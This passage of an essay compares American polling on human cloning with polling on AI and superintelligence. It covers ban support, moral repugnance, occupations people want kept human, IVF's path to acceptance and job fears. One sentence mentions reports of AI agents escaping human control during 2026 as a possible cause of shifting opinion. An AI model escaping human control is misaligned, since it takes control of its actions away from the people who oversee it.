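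Disapproval doesn't necessarily stop people, either. Extramarital affairs were the only behavior on Gallup's 2026 list that more people condemned than cloning, with 89% calling them wrong. Many married people have affairs anyway, because they want to and because affairs, unlike cloning, don't require a laboratory.

### Polls on superintelligence

Four surveys from 2025 and 2026 come closest to asking about AI what Gallup asks about cloning:

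- Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 whether creating AI was wrong regardless of its benefits.
- Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. It mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks.
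- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies.
- Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 about Sanders and Casar's proposal, according to Common Dreams.

| Survey | Position | Agree | Take the opposite view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Cloning humans is morally wrong | 86% | 9% |
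| Eom and colleagues | Creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits | 26.5% | 49.5% |
| Bryson Gillette | No one should ever develop superhuman AI | 30% | 16% would let companies develop it as usual or faster |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban AI more powerful than today's, instead of requiring safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

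The last two rows describe fairly similar bans, yet support was 21% in June and 68% in September. The main reason is probably that Data for Progress asked voters to support or oppose a ban, while the AI Policy Institute offered safety standards as an alternative. Opinion may also have shifted over the summer, as people heard reports of AI agents escaping human control. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, the ban won 63% to 17%. Most Americans seem to prefer safety rules to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

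Gallup never asked about cloning with safety standards, so the comparison with AI is slightly unfair to AI's opponents. But in a 2001 Time/CNN poll, few people thought even sympathetic reasons would justify cloning a person. Only 20% accepted it to help infertile couples, and 10% accepted it for parents who had lost a child.

Opposition to superintelligence is more conditional. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. This includes 30% who would never allow it, while the other 34% or so would allow it once developers had shown it to be safe and controllable. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

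Much of this opposition comes from fear. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though they worried more about people using it to harm others. That fear could fade if companies convinced the public that their systems were safe, even if they weren't.

Americans also have different expectations of cloning and superintelligence. In 1998, about two-thirds predicted that human cloning would not be legal in 2025. In 2025, 67% thought someone would develop superhuman AI, and only 23% thought the government or technical obstacles would prevent it. Grace describes norms as working because each person expects others to disapprove. If that is right, a belief that someone will build superintelligence anyway could weaken a norm against it.

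### Disapproving of AI and using it

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too fast. The share was 63% in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and 64% in October (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In October, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

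People can think AI is moving too fast without thinking it is wrong. Eom and colleagues found that 59% of Americans expected AI to cross boundaries that should never be crossed, but fewer than half as many thought it was wrong to create AI. The researchers gave self-driving cars and music recommendations as examples of AI, which may have lowered the second figure, since few people find music recommendations abhorrent.

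Many of the people who worry about AI also use it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 46% of adults used AI tools at least weekly, and heavy regulation was popular even among daily users. Gallup (2026) reports that young adults have become more negative about AI despite adopting it.

A minority of people have a moral objection to AI that affects their behavior. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covers four studies, including surveys of representative samples of Americans about several applications. Between 6% and 44% were outright opposed to using AI, depending on the application. Most opponents gave answers typical of moral conviction, saying they would object regardless of the consequences, how little AI people used, or where they used it. People who opposed one application also tended to oppose the others, which may reflect a general feeling about AI.

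The researchers gave some of the same people a task in which using AI would help them, either 75 or 573 days after the survey. Participants whose moral opposition had been one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. So these people acted on their stated opposition even when it meant giving up useful help. But Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who worked on the research, stresses that people who moralize AI are a minority. Most of the country, by contrast, objects to cloning on moral grounds.

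### Which jobs people want to keep human

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate practical objections to AI from moral ones. According to *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 2,357 American adults rated a selection from 940 occupations twice, first for AI as it was at the time and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and cost less. The researchers also measured how morally repugnant people found the use of AI in each job, on a scale from 1 to 7.

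The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. People objected on principle to automating 12% of occupations, and improving the AI made no difference. For the remaining 30% or so, people didn't support automation even with the better AI, but didn't rule it out on principle. Repugnance scores were 5.91 for clergy and 5.86 for childcare workers, compared with 2.17 for file clerks.

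The participants gave 23,570 ratings, or only about 25 per occupation, so the exact ranking of similar jobs means little. The rise from 30% to 58% is more reliable because it uses all the ratings. But participants were responding to a sentence about a better machine, and people might react differently to a real one, especially in their own workplace.

Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* found 94% to 96% support for AI that only helps a human worker. The Quinnipiac University Poll from March 2026 found a similar preference in medicine. Even if AI read medical scans more accurately than people, 81% would want both AI and a human to read them. Only 14% wanted a human alone, and 3% wanted AI alone.

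These results favor banning applications rather than capabilities, because a capability ban would also take away help that nearly everyone accepts. A legislature could bar AI from acting as a preacher or therapist without stopping anyone from building a more capable model. Illinois did something like this in August 2025, when it forbade companies to offer AI therapy in place of a licensed professional but let therapists use AI for administrative work.

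### Repugnance as a limit on markets

The economist Alvin Roth discussed Friis and Riley's study in a 2026 blog post, *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* His 2007 article, *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, had introduced many economists to the idea of repugnance. He calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and other people don't want them to. In 1998, for example, Californians voted to ban the sale of horse meat for human consumption, although they were already free not to eat it themselves. Roth argues that such disapproval can limit a market almost as much as a technical obstacle can.

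Repugnance in this sense doesn't require disgust. Most people admire someone who gives a kidney to a stranger, but nearly every country forbids selling one. Roth helped design exchanges that let patients swap donors when their relatives are willing but unsuitable, so more patients get kidneys without anyone paying for one. Similarly, the public's wish for a human to check an AI's work may lead companies to change how they sell AI rather than stop selling it.

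Cloning a child fits Roth's definition well. A couple and a doctor might both be willing, and the public wants to stop them. Superintelligence fits less well, because many of its opponents think it could kill them. They are more like people living downstream from a chemical plant, who would probably stop objecting if they were sure it wouldn't poison the river.

Roth also points out that repugnance can change in either direction. The medieval Church condemned lending money at interest, which is now an ordinary business. Slavery was once a legal trade in much of the world, and now almost everyone finds it abhorrent.

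### How IVF became ordinary

IVF is the best example of revulsion fading in reproductive medicine. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that making babies this way was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in July 1978. Within weeks, about 60% of Americans told Gallup that they favored the procedure. By 2024, 82% called it morally acceptable. Americans are still divided over destroying frozen embryos left over from IVF, which 49% think is acceptable and 43% think is wrong.

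In 2001, almost seven in ten Americans said that human cloning was against God's will. IVF shows that even this kind of objection can fade quickly. But Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was healthy, her parents were sympathetic, and millions of other couples also struggled to conceive. She was also the genetic child of both her parents, so the family looked like any other.

Before cloning could win public acceptance as IVF did, someone would have to produce a healthy cloned child, which the bans forbid and the failure rate makes unlikely. Until then, people will never meet a clone who might change their minds, so a ban helps preserve the disapproval that supports it. Demand would also have to be much higher, since most infertile couples have safer options.

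Doctors' opposition to cloning was more conditional than the public's. The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, whose members could have made money from cloning, rejected it in 2000. According to Daar, the committee's judgment applied only while the procedure's safety was uncertain, the ethical issues needed more study, and infertile couples had other options.

Animal cloning shows that technical success isn't enough to win public acceptance. Scientists have cloned many healthy animals since Dolly, and companies sell cloned pets. Yet the share of Americans who find animal cloning acceptable rose from 31% in 2001 to 40% in 2018, then fell to a record low of 27% in 2026. Most people get no noticeable benefit from cloned cows, but many know a family with a child conceived through IVF.

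People began benefiting from AI before most of them had thought about a ban, so a general taboo on AI would have to overcome existing habits. Superintelligence is more like IVF before 1978, since people have only heard about it. If it arrived and cured a major disease, opposition could collapse as opposition to IVF did after Louise Brown's birth. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 67% thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. A disaster could turn that fear into lasting revulsion.

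### Colbourn's prediction about jobs

In 2023 Colbourn expected people to feel disgust at AI once it controlled robots that could do their jobs, perhaps within a year or two. He was right that people would like AI less. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In the same poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

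But these are mostly fears about income. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks. He could worry about that without finding the trucks repulsive. He might stop worrying if he had another way to earn a living, whereas people who think cloning is wrong don't usually want compensation for it.

A survey of office workers supports Colbourn less than it first appears to. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports that 29% of employees, and 44% of Gen Z workers, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Some refused to use the tools or deliberately did poor work to make AI look bad. But the survey also counted people who put company information into AI tools their employer hadn't approved. They broke the rules to use AI, which is the opposite of being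 disgusted by it. One of the survey's two sponsors, Writer, sells AI to businesses.

Friis and Riley's results count against Colbourn's prediction, since support for automation rose when people imagined AI that could do a job better and more cheaply. But their participants were mostly judging other people's jobs, which they may be more willing to automate than their own. Colbourn's prediction was also about robots, which have so far replaced few of the people in these surveys. His timeline of one or two years was too short, but the disgust he expected could still come later.

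For now, hostility to AI may have more effect through local disputes over data centers. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them, when many communities were worried about energy costs. People who block a data center because of their electricity bills can slow AI development without objecting to it morally, but a company can often satisfy them by paying for the power or building somewhere else.
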